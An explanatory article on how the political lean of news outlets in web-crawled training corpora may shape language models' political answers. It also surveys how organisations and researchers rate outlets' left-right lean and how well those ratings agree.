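# The political lean of news sources in training data and its effect on language models

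## How news text reaches a language model

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the public web and includes journalism. Because news organisations differ in their politics, researchers have asked whether the political lean of the news sources in the training text affects the model's political answers. Most of their work concerns the United States and English text; the main exception deals with Chinese state media.

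In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that around 13 percent of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices. The earlier studies they review mostly found that models give left-leaning or libertarian answers, but did not establish where those answers come from.

### From web page to training corpus

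The pretraining corpus is the collection of text a model first learns to predict. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

Most developers who disclose their sources start with Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers them for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages. More than 80 percent of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024).

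Common Crawl is a sample of the web, according to the staff whom Baack interviewed. They reject the common description of it as a copy of the internet, and they do not know how large the web is. Since 2017 the crawler has chosen sites mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain. In its standard form, the score of domain *x* is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other domain *y*, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from *y* to *x*. A domain with a high score is more likely to enter a crawl and has more of its pages copied. A national newspaper that thousands of sites link to should therefore contribute more than a county weekly. The formula does not take politics into account, but people on the left and the right may not link to their preferred outlets equally often. Publishers can also keep the crawler from copying their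 pages by blocking it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors.

The raw archive makes poor training material because it contains menus, error messages, advertising and many duplicates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that only 58 percent of the archive's 194.9 billion page captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text. Developers therefore train on filtered versions, four of which recur in research on political content. The table is based on the descriptions in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

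| Corpus | Builder | Main steps after the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | Keep English pages; keep only lines that end in punctuation; drop pages containing a word from a block list; remove repeated three-line passages |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute | Extract the main text; keep English; apply rules on length and repetition; remove exact and near duplicates |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | Block adult sites; keep English; apply quality rules, some taken from C4; remove near duplicates within each crawl |
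| Dolma (its web portion) | Allen Institute for AI | Identify the language; apply quality rules and a toxicity filter; remove duplicate addresses, documents and paragraphs |

Filtering removed most of the English text collected for C4, which came from a single web crawl in April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the crawl's English pages contained 1.4 trillion tokens before filtering and 156 billion after. The *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were all among the 25 websites with the most tokens in C4. None of the filtering rules mentions politics, but a rule can unintentionally change whose writing is kept. The C4 block list exists mainly to remove pornography, but Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

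Duplicate removal matters particularly for news, because hundreds of sites may carry the same agency report. FineWeb's deduplication program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and compares compressed fingerprints of those runs, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints agree in any one group. For documents that share a proportion *s* of their runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 percent at *s* = 0.75 and about 5 percent at *s* = 0.5. The program then keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates. So if two hundred sites in one crawl print an agency report almost unchanged, roughly one copy survives, with the address of whichever outlet was picked. If a newspaper rewrites half the report, its version will probably stay in the corpus.

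The same news report can appear in more than one web crawl. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, but this cut the oldest crawls by as much as 90 percent and barely improved the models trained on the remaining text. They instead removed duplicates within each crawl separately.

All of this describes corpora that outsiders can inspect. Several of the largest companies run their own crawlers, and the leading developers increasingly keep their pretraining data secret. Most of what researchers know about the news in training data therefore comes from open corpora, and they have to assume that the closed ones are similar.

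### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model reads a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Formally, it reduces the sum of −log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*) over all positions *t* in the text. Some older models instead learned, on the same principle, to fill in a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.

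If "the senator's tax cut was" is followed by "reckless" more often than by "overdue" in a corpus, a model trained on that corpus will tend to give "reckless" the higher probability. Training does not treat opinion as a separate category, and the text does not identify its publisher unless the outlet's name appears in it. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is unreliable at answering questions or following instructions.

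Further pretraining continues the same prediction training on additional, selected text. Developers use it to strengthen particular skills. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its open model Olmo 3 on 100 billion selected tokens after the main run (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Researchers use it in experiments, training an existing base model a little longer on, say, right-wing news and checking whether its political answers change.

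Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first learns to imitate example conversations. It then trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family used 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining run, 150 billion for the selected material after it and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. It can still matter for politics, because it comes last and directly shapes how the model answers people.

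### Outlet lean, document lean and model lean

In discussions of political bias in training data, it is easy to confuse the lean of an outlet, a document and a model. Outlet lean is the position on a left-right scale that a rating method assigns to a whole news organisation or web domain. Document lean is the left, neutral or right label given to a single text, regardless of who published it. Model lean is the political direction of a model's answers to a stated set of questions, and it may change if the questions change.

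An outlet, a document it publishes and a model trained on that document can each have a different political lean, as an invented example shows. The *Prairie Ledger* endorses Republican candidates and runs conservative columnists, so a rating service places it on the right. It publishes a news agency report that the state senate has voted 31 to 18 to lower the top income-tax rate from 6 to 5 percent, and that the budget office expects revenue to fall by $400 million. The outlet leans right, but this document is neutral. A developer then trains a model on a corpus that includes the page. On a later test of political lean, the model argues against state tax cuts for high earners and its other answers also lean left, so the model is rated as left-leaning. It may have learned only the vote count from the report, and not a position on taxes.

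An audit by web address counts a neutral article from a right-leaning outlet as right-leaning, while an audit that classifies the text counts it as neutral. The two methods can give quite different totals, though neither is wrong. Ceron and colleagues use 4,434 articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019. Human annotators had judged each article separately, rating about 60 percent neutral, 26 percent left and 14 percent right. For a separate check, Ceron and colleagues also labelled each outlet left-leaning if it had more left than right articles and right-leaning otherwise, which made 74 outlets left-leaning and 20 right-leaning. This rule has no neutral category, so an outlet with 90 neutral articles, six left and four right counts as left-leaning.

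Labels on individual documents can also miss an outlet's political lean. An editor may express a position entirely through the choice of stories, for example by putting crime on the front page every day while keeping each report neutral. A rating of the outlet might reflect this lean.

### The chain from outlet to answer

The claim that partisan news sources give language models their politics depends on four links, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

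1. **Outlets have a lean.** Rating organisations and academics score outlets by reading their content or by looking at the politics of their audiences. Studies that compare these scores show how far one can trust them. For the model's sake the lean must also be present in the text, because a model learns from the articles and never meets the readers.

2. **The corpus contains their text in unequal amounts.** Audits test this by matching the web addresses in a corpus against a list of rated outlets. Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, made such work easier by publishing standardised address data for C4, RefinedWeb and a third corpus, CulturaX. The balance can also shift over time: Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, studied which outlets close their sites to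 AI crawlers and found that the blocking is uneven across the political spectrum.

3. **The model absorbs the lean.** One line of work compares the positions that documents take on policy issues with the positions that models take. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation and say plainly that it does not establish cause. Experiments with further pretraining come closer, because there the researcher changes the text and watches the answers.

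4. **Later training does not remove it.** Here the evidence comes from testing the same model before and after post-training, which outsiders can do only when a developer releases the intermediate versions.

Finding left-leaning news in a chatbot's training data and a left lean in its answers is weak evidence that the news caused the lean. The training data might contain far more text from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones, but the extra text may consist of recipes and match reports. The lean might also come from academic papers, internet forums or the people who wrote the model's example conversations.

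The experiments are also limited because they train a model on concentrated partisan text, whereas in an ordinary corpus the same text is scattered among trillions of other tokens.

The fourth link, that the lean from pretraining survives post-training, is hard to test. Ceron and colleagues report that the base version of Olmo 3 already takes positions in the same direction as the finished versions, as one would expect if the lean survives. But they also found that the political documents in Olmo 3's post-training data are more heavily skewed to the left than those in its pretraining data. Comparing the base and finished versions therefore cannot show whether post-training preserved the original lean or supplied a new one.

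### Why news might count for more than its share

News is only one of many kinds of web text, but it may influence a model more than its small share of tokens suggests. Professional editing produces full sentences, correct punctuation and articles of reasonable length, which help pages pass the filters applied to web text. C4 dropped any page with fewer than five sentences, a rule that affects forum replies and product listings much more than newspaper articles.

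Agencies, aggregators and mirror sites spread the same report across many domains, and rewritten versions can escape duplicate removal. Repeated crawling also creates duplicates. Baack reports that around half of the URLs in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, so a corpus that removes duplicates only within each crawl can hold the same article several times.

Subject matter may be the most important factor. In the four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled, an average of only 5.4 percent of documents took an identifiable left or right position. If most web text is not about politics, a source that covers elections, taxes and immigration every day will make up a larger share of the political text than of all the text.

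These points only suggest a hypothesis about influence. They concern how much political news gets into a corpus and how often it recurs, not how much a token of news affects a model's answers compared with a token from a blog or a court ruling. Most articles in the American sample were neutral, which also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their news. Penedo and colleagues used this design to compare filters, training more than 70 models of up to 1.71 billion parameters using about 80,000 hours on high-end processors, but they tested the models on knowledge and reasoning, not politics.

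## How news outlets are rated for political lean

Rating organisations and academics place news outlets on a left-right scale in four main ways. They ask people to read an outlet's content and judge it, look at the politics of the people who share its links, compare its language with that of politicians, or score many individual articles and average the results. What counts as bias varies by method, and so does the meaning of a zero score. One outlet may score zero because a politically mixed panel saw no lean in it, and another because Democrats and Republicans share its links at equal rates.

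### Panels and editors

AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into five categories: Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right. It treats bias as something people perceive, holds that no accurate measure of it exists, and aims to report the average judgement of Americans. It mainly uses two methods, a review by a trained panel and a survey of people who do not know which outlet they are reading.

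For an editorial review, AllSides gathers six to nine panelists, with equal numbers who describe themselves as left, centre and right. Each panelist first works alone, reviewing the outlet's homepage, recent articles, photographs and archived pages up to six months old. The panel then meets to compare impressions, and members may change their minds. Each member then rates the outlet from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). AllSides averages the ratings within the left, centre and right groups and then averages the three results. Scores between −0.99 and +0.99 count as Center, scores from 1 to 2.99 on either side as Lean Left or Lean Right, and anything beyond that as Left or Right. For example, if the left-leaning members average −0.5, the centrists −1.5 and the right-leaning members −4, the outlet scores −2.0 and is rated Lean Left. The panel can replace the calculated score only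 if every member agrees.

AllSides gives its panelists no scoring rubric because, it argues, fixed weights introduce their own bias. For example, an article might have a neutral photograph, rated 0 out of 10 for bias, and a sensational headline, rated 8. Averaging the two gives 4, although most readers would think the headline outweighs the photograph. However, without a rubric, outsiders cannot reconstruct how a panel reached its number. In February, AllSides (2026) introduced a more structured variant, in which six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven full articles drawn at random from several days of the outlet's homepage. The articles count for more than the headlines.

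In the blind survey, members of the public rate ten items without branding: top headlines from two days and the outlet's main stories on two major news events. AllSides weights the answers so that the unequal sizes of the political groups do not skew the result. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark* (2026) describes the May 2026 survey, which had 643 respondents, of whom 171 described themselves as Lean Right and only 49 as Right. If every group counts equally, whatever its share of the population, one Right respondent has about three and a half times the influence of one Lean Right respondent.

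An outlet can get a Center rating from such a survey even when most respondents don't consider it neutral. In May 2026, about 40 percent of respondents placed the libertarian magazine *Reason* on the left and about 40 percent placed it on the right, so its average rating was −0.02. People agreed more about the cable channel MS NOW, which every political group rated as Left on average in the survey for AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025).

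The choice of items also affects ratings. For example, AllSides rated *The Bulwark*, a politics site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, as Lean Right until a review in December 2025 gave it −3.57, which is Left. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Bloomberg, The Bulwark, Telegraph, Reuters, Christian Broadcasting Network* (2026) reports a survey that spring in which 381 respondents put it at −6.57. In May, different respondents reading different items put it at −1.60, or Lean Left. The surveys use a longer scale than the panels, from −9 to +9, but the category boundaries are the same. AllSides acknowledges that a survey covers only a small part of an outlet's content, and it combines surveys with other evidence to decide a rating. It also publishes a confidence level for each rating. It does not rate accuracy, because it holds that a publication can be both accurate and biased.

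Ad Fontes Media, another American company, scores individual articles and programmes and then combines the scores into a rating for the outlet. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by the company's founder, Otero, with Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026), describes the procedure. At least three analysts, including one each from the left, the centre and the right, read an article separately. They score its lean from −42 to +42 and its reliability from 0 to 64. For lean, they consider whether the article advocates a political position, how it describes issues and opponents, and whether its choice of topic or omissions favour one side. If all the scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts discuss the article and may adjust their scores. If they still disagree, a second panel takes over.

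Otero and colleagues define the scale by the positions of current American elected officials. For example, the boundary between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" lies at the position of each major party's median leader. If those positions shift, the same article can receive a different score a few years later. Since March 2025 the company has judged foreign outlets' domestic coverage against the politics of their own countries, so a German newspaper and an American one can both score zero while holding quite different views on health care. Otero and colleagues also warn that content can score near the middle because it argues for centrist views, balances partisan arguments from both sides, reports facts plainly or has nothing to do with politics.

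Ad Fontes considers a web or print outlet fully rated only after scoring at least 15 of its articles. Staff choose the articles that the outlet displays most prominently, because publishers often use opinionated pieces to attract readers. The company also gives extra weight to articles far from the centre, using a secret formula. For example, an outlet with eight news reports at 0 and two columns at −20 has a plain average of −4, but it would score −8.6 if each column counted three times as much as a report. Otero and colleagues attribute the left lean of the *New York Times* and the right lean of the *Wall Street Journal* largely to their opinion sections. This method is a reasonable way to describe what an outlet promotes to its readers, but a web crawler also copies less prominent articles, so the score may overstate the lean of the average page that reaches a training corpus.

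Media Bias/Fact Check relies on editors and contributors who apply a published rubric, with its primary editor having the final word. They examine at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets out four components, each scored from −10 (left) to +10 (right):

| Component | Weight | What the editors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Economic system | 35% | The economic ideas the source promotes, from communism to unregulated capitalism |
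| Social values | 35% | Progressive or traditional positions on matters such as abortion, immigration and climate change |
| News reporting | 15% | Balance in story selection and within straight news stories |
| Editorial bias | 15% | Opinion pieces and emotionally loaded language |

The overall score is the weighted sum of the component scores. A source between −1.9 and +1.9 is rated "Least Biased", one from 2 to 4.9 on either side is Left-Center or Right-Center, and one from 5 is Left or Right, with a further category for extremes at 8 and beyond. In the organisation's own example, a source with −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news reporting and 0 on editorials scores about −4.25, which is Left-Center. A source with −5 on economics, −5 on social values, 0 on news reporting and −5 on editorials would get the same total, but its news reporting is rated as balanced, while the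 first source's leans left. Measuring the lean of the straight news in a model's training data therefore requires the component scores as well as the total.

The organisation also rates factuality, meaning how accurate a source's reporting is, on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact checks make up 40 percent of the score, the quality of sourcing 25 percent, openness about ownership and authorship 25 percent, and one-sidedness 10 percent. Because one-sidedness counts towards the score, factuality is not completely independent of lean. A source with a perfect record on everything else loses its "Very High" rating if the editors find even slight favouritism.

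These ratings appeal to anyone who wants to match them against millions of web pages, mainly because they cover many outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 9,850 active sources, with an average score of +1.0. The current rubric applies only to sources that the editors have reviewed or re-reviewed since January 2025, so the database still contains judgements made under older rules.

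### The politics of the audience

An audience score measures an outlet's lean by the party affiliation of the people who share or read it, so nobody has to judge the content. The score relies on people's tendency to share news they find agreeable. If Republicans share a site's links much more often than Democrats do, the site probably appeals to the right.

The best-known version for web domains comes from Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, who needed it to study whether Google's results favoured sites with partisan audiences. They used about half a million Twitter accounts that they could link to American voter registration records, which in many states include a party. For each domain, let *r* be the fraction of the Republicans in this panel who shared a link to it, and *d* the fraction of the Democrats. The score is

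(*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

A domain scores −1 if only Democrats share it, +1 if only Republicans share it, and 0 if the same fraction of each group shares it.

Suppose the panel contains 300,000 Democrats and 200,000 Republicans, and that 6,000 of the Democrats and 8,000 of the Republicans have shared links to the invented *Prairie Ledger*. Then *d* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.04, and the score is 0.02 / 0.06, or about +0.33. Using the raw counts would give 2,000 / 14,000, or about +0.14, which is lower because the panel has more Democrats. Since the score depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, +0.33 means Republicans are twice as likely as Democrats to share the domain, and +0.5 means they are three times as likely.

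The formula doesn't adjust for a domain's popularity. A blog shared by only three people in the panel, all Democrats, scores −1, the same as a large site shared by thousands of Democrats and no Republicans. To limit such chance results, Robertson and colleagues dropped domains with fewer than 50 shares.

Facebook's researchers had already built a similar measure in *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015). They used data from about 10 million American users who stated their ideology in their profiles. They gave each news story the average ideology of the users who shared it, and published averages for 500 widely shared websites. They cautioned that this measures who shares the content, not slant in the content itself.

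The difference between the lean of an outlet's audience and the lean of its text matters for language models because they are trained on the text. Two newspapers may print the same agency report, one for a mostly Democratic city and the other for a mostly Republican county. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, point out that audience measures can score these identical copies differently. People may also share a site for its football coverage or because they live nearby. An audience score can still be a useful stand-in for the lean of the text, but someone has to check it against the text first.

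### Comparison with politicians' language

Economists have scored news outlets by comparing their language with the millions of words in speeches by members of Congress. They find the member whose language an outlet most resembles, and use that member's voting record to place the outlet on a left-right scale. By this measure, an outlet leans left if its language resembles that of left-leaning politicians.

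Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, compared how often members of Congress cited each of about 200 think tanks and policy groups in speeches between 1993 and 2002 with how often 20 American news outlets cited the same groups in their news coverage. They left out citations that criticised a group or attached an ideological label to it. They placed the politicians on a scale using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group that scores members on selected votes. On their adjusted version of the scale, a score near 0 is very conservative and a score near 100 is very liberal.

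Their statistical model gives the probability that a member of Congress with score *xᵢ*, when citing some group, cites group *j*:

exp(*aⱼ* + *bⱼxᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(*aₖ* + *bₖxᵢ*)

Here *aⱼ* reflects how often people cite the group in general, and *bⱼ* reflects how much its appeal grows as members of Congress become more liberal. The same formula applies to a news outlet, except that its score *c* is unknown. Groseclose and Milyo estimated all the values together, choosing those that made the observed citations by politicians and journalists most probable.

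Suppose there are only two groups, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and the speeches show that the natural logarithm of the ratio of left to right citations equals −2 + 0.04*x*, where *x* is the member's score. A member with a score of 50 then cites the two groups equally often. A newspaper that cites the left-leaning group twice as often has a log ratio of 0.69, so its score is 2.69 / 0.04, or about 67, which is the score of a moderately liberal member of Congress.

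Groseclose and Milyo found that 18 of their 20 outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress, whose score was about 50. The *New York Times* scored 73.7. The exceptions were Fox News's *Special Report* at 39.7 and the *Washington Times* at 35.4. These scores depend on why people cite a group. The American Civil Liberties Union, which most Americans would place on the left, scored almost exactly in the centre, partly because Republicans quoted its opposition to a campaign finance bill. A journalist may cite a left-leaning research group because it has the best figures on poverty, without sharing its politics.

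Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured newspapers' slant by ordinary phrases instead of citations. Republicans in Congress said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax", and newspapers also have to choose between such terms. They computed a chi-squared statistic for two-word and three-word phrases in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, which is large when the parties use a phrase at rates that differ by more than chance would explain. They kept 1,000 of the most partisan phrases and used them to score newspapers in two steps.

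1. For each phrase *p*, they took its share of a member's total use of the listed phrases. They fitted a straight line, *aₚ* + *bₚy*, that relates this share to *y*, the proportion of the vote that George W. Bush won in the member's constituency in 2004. A positive *bₚ* marks a phrase that members from Republican areas favour.
2. For each newspaper, they measured the corresponding shares *fₚ* and found the value of *y* that fits them best: Σ *bₚ*(*fₚ* − *aₚ*) / Σ *bₚ*², summing over all the phrases.

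Suppose the list has only two phrases, and the line is 0.1 + 0.8*y* for "death tax" and 0.9 − 0.8*y* for "estate tax." A newspaper uses "death tax" 40 percent of the time and "estate tax" 60 percent. Subtracting the *aₚ* values, 0.1 and 0.9, from these shares gives 0.3 and −0.3, so the estimate is (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.375. The newspaper uses these phrases like a member of Congress from a district where Bush won 37.5 percent of the vote.

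Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the method to 433 American daily newspapers. They found that readers prefer newspapers whose slant matches their own politics, and that newspapers adjust their slant in response. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, while the identity of the owner explained far less. This finding helps explain why audience scores and text scores might agree, since a newspaper's text would partly reflect its readers' politics.

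Phrase counts are closer than audience scores to what a language model learns, but they cannot fully separate how an outlet describes a subject from which subjects it covers. For example, "natural gas" was among the most Republican phrases of 2005, and a newspaper in a gas-producing region will print it often whatever its politics. The phrase lists also have to be recalculated from newer speeches, because a list built from the debates of 2005 would miss most of the political vocabulary of 2026.

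### Averaging scores of single articles

Researchers can also judge a large number of articles and average the scores for each outlet. Ad Fontes does this for prominent articles, using its own weights. Academic studies usually sample articles at random or score an outlet's whole output, which better represents what the outlet ordinarily publishes.

In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) started with 803,146 stories that 15 American outlets published over twelve months. They used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify the 14 percent that were about politics. They recruited 749 people online to judge a random sample of 10,502 of these political stories. The judges rated how positive or negative each article was towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. The article's lean was the difference between the two ratings, so a report that is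 negative towards Republicans and neutral towards Democrats counts as left-leaning. Under this definition, an article that argues for a higher minimum wage without favouring either party could count as neutral.

The outlets ranked in much the same order as in earlier studies, but closer together. Except on political scandals, most coverage favoured neither party. Outlets showed a lean mainly by criticising one side and rarely by praising the other. Two outlets that are far apart on an audience scale may therefore differ only slightly in how their articles treat the parties.

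Braghieri and colleagues used a language model to score articles on a much larger scale. They collected about 3.3 million English-language articles that roughly 100 of the most-visited American outlets published online in 2019. They used a classifier to keep the 1,054,124 that dealt with politics and public affairs, including opinion pieces. Two expert raters and a research assistant labelled a sample on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to +3 (very right-wing). The researchers trained the language model further on 3,033 of the labelled articles, set aside 726 to check it, and used it to score the rest. This training raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts' labels from 0.50 to 0.71, where 1 would mean both put the articles in the same order.

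Ceron and colleagues used 4,434 human-scored articles from this project, drawn from 94 outlets. Later work calls this collection NEWSLEAN and numbers its seven-point scale from 1 to 7. Gaps in the project's coverage affect its use with training corpora. Braghieri and colleagues excluded foreign outlets such as the BBC and news agencies such as the Associated Press. They also left out several well-known American sites, including those of the *Wall Street Journal* and the Daily Wire, because their software did not appear to capture the full text.

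When the researchers scored each article, they found that about 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles within the same outlet and about 30 percent was between outlets. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local or international reporting. An audit that rates articles by their outlet's web address will therefore mislabel many of them, but the errors may cancel out over a large sample if it has roughly the same mix of opinion, national and local news as the articles used to rate the outlet.

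The table compares the methods. Its figures for Ad Fontes come from Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*.

| Method | Unit judged | Definition of the centre | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Whole outlet, from samples of its online content | The average verdict of raters from across the political spectrum | More than 1,400 outlets and writers |
| Ad Fontes Media | Single article or programme, combined into an outlet score | Between the positions of current officials on the left and the right | More than 4,770 sources, of which over 2,950 are web or print |
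| Media Bias/Fact Check | Whole outlet, from at least 10 headlines and 5 stories | Centrist economic and social positions, with balanced news and editorials | 9,850 active sources |
| Robertson and colleagues | Web domain, through the people who share it | Equal fractions of registered Democrats and Republicans share it | Domains with at least 50 shares on Twitter |
| Bakshy, Messing and Adamic | Shared story, averaged by website | The stated ideologies of the people who share it balance out | 500 websites |
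| Groseclose and Milyo | An outlet's citations of policy groups | The average member of Congress | 20 American outlets |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | A newspaper's use of 1,000 partisan phrases | The language of a member from an evenly divided constituency | 433 American daily newspapers |
| Budak, Goel and Rao | Single article, averaged by outlet | Equally favourable to both parties | 15 American outlets |
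| Braghieri and colleagues | Single article, averaged by outlet | The midpoint of the expert raters' scale | About 100 American outlets, 2019 only |

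## What outlet ratings get right and wrong

Different rating methods put American news outlets in roughly the same left-to-right order. Anyone auditing training data also has to decide where the centre lies and treat an outlet's rating as information about its articles. Most objections to outlet ratings concern these two steps.

### How closely the ratings agree

*DomainDemo* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison. Yang and colleagues used Robertson and colleagues' formula to compute audience scores for more than 129,000 web domains, based on links that a panel of American Twitter users shared between May 2011 and April 2022. They then compared these scores with seven existing sets. The table gives the rank correlations.

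| Compared with | Kind of evidence | Domains in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy, Messing and Adamic | Facebook audience | 398 | 0.94 |
| A joint scale for politicians, users and news sources | Sharing on Twitter | 179 | 0.93 |
| Scores from a Facebook link dataset | Facebook audience | 2,480 | 0.92 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Editors' judgement | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| AllSides ratings | Mainly panels and blind surveys | 189 | 0.74 |
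| AllSides community ratings | Votes by website users | 189 | 0.61 |
| Ratings collected by Robertson and colleagues | Paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

Audience scores agree closely with each other, even across platforms, but less closely with ratings by people who judge the outlet itself. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) reports the same pattern for another set of audience scores, which correlated at 0.94 with a Pew Research survey of outlets' audiences, 0.75 with AllSides ratings and 0.46 with ratings by paid online workers.

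In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared Media Bias/Fact Check's lean ratings of 27 American outlets with answers to AllSides surveys. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Democratic respondents, 0.85 for independents and 0.75 for Republicans. So Media Bias/Fact Check's editors rank the outlets in broadly the same order as each political group does, though they agree least with Republicans.

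*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of factuality ratings and found correlations between pairs ranging from 0.32 to 0.86. The sets differ more in the scores they give than in how they rank sites. With every set rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the sites rated by a group of professional fact-checkers scored below 0.60, against 29 percent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Part of this gap arises because 40 of the 60 sites the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. Even so, a researcher who applies one set's cut-off to another will get a very different count of unreliable outlets.

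The choice of list can also change a finding about politics. *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views* (2021) examined whether a news source's affinity with anti-vaccine groups on Facebook was related to its political lean. The correlation was 0.14 across 961 sources rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.47 across 191 rated by AllSides. The lists cover different outlets, so the difference may not come from the ratings themselves. Repeating an analysis with several lists is a sensible precaution, and *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) does this. Its main result, that the politics of a user's location mattered more to the lean of search results than the politics of the user's browsing history, held up when the researchers changed the list.

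### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. High correlations between ratings show reliability. They would also show validity if raters made mistakes independently, but raters may share a mistaken impression of an outlet.

Suppose two organisations each score an outlet as *T* + *R* + *e*, where *T* is the lean of its text, *R* is the part of its reputation that the text does not justify, and *e* is the organisation's own random error. If *T* and *R* each have a variance of 1, *e* has a variance of 0.5, and all the terms are uncorrelated, the two organisations' scores have a correlation of (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.80. Each organisation's score has a correlation of 1 / √2.5, or about 0.63, with the lean of the text. A larger variance in *R* would raise the first correlation and lower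 the second.

Raters consult outlets' reputations. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) quotes AllSides as saying that, for initial ratings, its editors often look into what other media and organisations have reported about an outlet's politics. Some lists also share data. The Iffy index, one of the six sets that Lin and colleagues compared, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check gave low credibility ratings, so the two are bound to agree to some extent.

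The best reply is to hide the publisher's name and check whether the outlets still fall in the same order. AllSides does this in its blind surveys. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) did it on a larger scale in *The Media Bias Detector*, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They collected more than 140,000 articles that ten large publishers displayed prominently on their homepages in 2024. The model scored each article from −5 (aligned with Democrats) to +5 (aligned with Republicans) without being told who published it. The publishers' average scores correlated at about 0.97 with the Facebook audience scores of Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, and at about 0.99 with the article judgements that Budak, Goel and Rao collected.

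This is good evidence that the familiar order reflects something in the text. But ten publishers ranging from HuffPost to Breitbart are easy to put in order, and the correlation might be much lower among two hundred regional newspapers.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) tests outlet ratings by comparing coverage of the same events. It uses the opening paragraphs of articles that AllSides selected from left, centre and right outlets for 9,982 news events between 2012 and 2024. On average, ChatGPT's scores for these paragraphs matched the outlets' ratings, and differences in which events the outlets covered cannot explain the match. However, AllSides selects these articles to highlight ideological contrasts, so they probably differ more than randomly chosen articles would.

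### The centre depends on the country and the year

Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of outlets can correlate perfectly even if the two groups disagree about where the centre is. If Republicans placed every outlet two steps further left than Democrats did, both groups would still rank the outlets in the same order, but an audit that counts left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would give different totals under the two sets of ratings.

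American ratings of foreign outlets can reflect an American view of politics. AllSides rates the BBC, the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera, but *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) points out that these ratings describe how Americans perceive them. Wenzel Neves and colleagues similarly caution that Media Bias/Fact Check designed its scale mainly for the United States and its two-party system, but they found that its ratings of 20 German outlets had correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with those of seven German political groups. The scale therefore appears to put German outlets in the right order, but the correlations cannot show whether its centre matches the German centre. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring an outlet separately in each country, as *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* does based on audiences.

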